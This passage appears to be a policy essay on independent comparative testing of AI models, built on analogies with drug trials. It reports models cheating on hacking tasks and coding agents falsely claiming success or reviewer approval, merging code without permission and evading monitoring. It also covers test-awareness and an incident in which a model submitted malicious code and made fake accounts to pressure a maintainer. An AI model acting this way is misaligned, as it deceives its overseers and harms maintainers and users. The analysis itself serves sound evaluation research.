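GRADE took so long that doctors had a new class of diabetes drug to consider before it ended. AI models change much faster, and a result for one version may not apply to the next. On Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen differ by more than 10 points, even though the two models belong to the same family and appear in the tracker less than a week apart. So a buyer can't rely on a developer's general reputation.

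The best approach is a permanent program that tests each important model when it comes out. AISI already tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Because it would test released models, the program would not need to ask companies for early access, which the White House interrupted in autumn 2026. But people would already be using a model by the time its results appeared.

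Such a program would need to compare every model with the same baseline, as ALLHAT compared each of its other drugs with chlorthalidone. Companies withdraw old models from sale, but testers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it in every round. If its score changes, the tasks, tools or scoring must have caused the change. The testers could then replace some of the tasks each year, before they leak into training data, and still compare new models with old ones.

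### Settings that work like a dose

A small change in instructions can alter a model's score more than switching models does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when nothing in the instructions prohibited it, and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

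The strict instructions worked better on some models than on others. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. The study's 1,518 runs are only enough for each model to try each task once under each set of instructions, so some of those four increases could be due to chance. Even so, two testers who used different instructions might rank the models differently.

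Cheating also inflated the ability scores. When models weren't given the warnings, they passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. A company that had never checked how its model got the answers could honestly report the higher figure.

The choice of settings can affect a comparison of AI models, much as the choice of dose can affect a drug trial, and the same remedies apply. Investigators can test every model with one standard setup and publish that setup in full. They can then run each model again with the settings and tools its developer recommends, to give each company a fair chance to show its product at its best. If the ranking is the same in both tests, the choice of settings probably doesn't explain it. If the ranking reverses, buyers need to know which setup is closer to their own.

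### Does a test score predict harm?

A cheating rate in a simulation, like a blood pressure reading in a drug trial, matters mainly as a predictor of real harm. But a model that cheats often in hacking contests might behave well when editing a spreadsheet.

Researchers have begun to measure how AI models behave in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organization. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. For example, some added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

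The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so they may not be typical of all coding. The 2% also can't be compared directly with the cheating rates in tests, because the tests measured different behavior. A public program could score the same behavior in both settings. The test would be a useful guide to risk if the models that cheated more in it also cheated more at work. If there were no relationship, the program would need a better test.

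Investigators need about 1,150 independent sessions per model, a manageable number, to distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate with the same power as before. But users choose their models, and those who pick a particular model may give it harder work. The analysis of health records on blood thinners probably went wrong for a similar reason. A large employer could avoid the problem by randomly assigning coding jobs to two models and having reviewers judge the work without knowing which model did it. That would be a full head-to-head trial, though it would suit common failures better than rare catastrophes, which no feasible number of sessions would reveal.

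### Models that notice the test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can often detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better during tests as a result, its score will overstate how well it behaves in normal use. A comparison would then favor the model that is best at recognizing tests, which may not be the safest one. Reviewing the model's actions and written reasoning may not expose the problem, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

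Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), objects that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to adjust the safety results.

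A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the most serious case in AISI's July incident, in which the earlier model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). In simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were not real, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

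Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that too easily believes this could make the same mistake in real use. Good behavior deserves less trust when the model suspects a test, since it may have acted well only because it thought someone was checking.

Testers can reduce the problem by building unpublished tasks from real work and sending them to released models through ordinary accounts. They can also measure it by giving each model two versions of a task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing the cheating rates. A large gap would mean the test score is a poor guide, but a small gap would be only partly reassuring because the model might have recognized both versions as tests, so a public comparison would still need evidence from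 real use.

### Who should pay, and who should pick the tester?

Developers accept outside assessment in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. But it recommends such assessments "where appropriate," and a company that decides what is appropriate can also choose a tester it expects to be lenient.

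The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

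AISI and CAISI have published their own tests, so Garcia and Singh go too far in saying that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies selected. The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness in their proposal, because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would then have the least information about the models that most needed testing. They also propose auditing companies individually, so the clearinghouse would have to give all its auditors the same protocol to compare rivals.

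Direct state funding, as with ALLHAT, CATIE and AISI, avoids fees from the companies whose products are being tested. It also lets investigators include any model they can buy or download, even without its maker's consent. But a government can cut the budget after an unwelcome result or to help its own AI industry.

Italy funds drug comparisons in a way that depends less on yearly budgets. Drug companies there pay a percentage of their promotional spending into a public fund, and part of that fund pays for non-commercial research. *Independent clinical research*, a page from the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), puts the charge at 5% and lists comparisons between medicines among the studies the fund supports. The rate has since risen to 7%, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution*. Companies had to declare their 2024 promotional spending and pay by April 30, 2025.

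The levy is attractive because companies can't opt out, and those that promote their products most pay the most toward independent research. But companies report their own spending, and the figure leaves out staff costs, although sales representatives have been central to drug promotion. The same levy would be even harder to apply to AI companies, because they also promote their models through free access and discounts. A small levy on revenue from AI models would be easier to define. A government could combine it with the clearinghouse's neutral assignment of testers, so that no developer could avoid paying or choose who examined its model.

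### Should the state do the testing itself?

AISI argues that independent tests, by governments or others, are legitimate because the testers have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to study. State institutes also have practical advantages. Intelligence and defense experts can help them judge threats, and developers have given AISI versions of models without the usual filters.

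But a government can have conflicts of its own, as the removal of CAISI's director and the reported pause in its public reports suggest. The British factsheet describes AISI as partnering with companies to strengthen their safeguards. An institute that helped fix a model may be slow to conclude that the fix failed, even if no minister interferes.

Garcia and Singh doubt that American agencies can remain neutral. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have put new limits on agencies' independence and expertise at a time of growing partisan influence. They would have private auditors do the testing under government oversight. Politicians would then have less direct influence over individual results, but officials could still use accreditation to punish an auditor they disliked.

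The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticizes the classified American tests of models' hacking ability because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside technical expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

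But those centers depend on government money, and under Liu's plan federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would help with technical errors but do much less about political pressure.

Having several testers with different funders is a better protection against both problems. Kouremetis reports that a government audit by CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while Dreadnode's own experiment found it in about a third of runs without special instructions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI searched old logs collected for other purposes, with different models and numbers of runs, and it warned that the results were not an absolute measure of any model's behavior. But someone who had seen only the government's figure could have concluded that cheating hardly mattered.

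Agreement between such testers would also be stronger evidence than a larger test by any one of them. A state institute, a university team and a private company are unlikely to have the same financial and political interests. If they all found that one model cheated less than another, bias toward that model's developer probably wouldn't explain the result. They could still make the same technical mistake, especially if they borrowed each other's tasks.

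Having more testers also has drawbacks. Each additional organization that holds a dangerous model without its filters adds to the chance that it leaks or causes harm, and AISI's incident shows that even a specialist institute can lose control. Most testers could therefore work with released models, leaving the riskiest tests to a few secure laboratories. Companies could also quote whichever tester ranked them highest. Testers could make that harder by agreeing on a common protocol for one main comparison and publishing those results together, and still run other tests separately.
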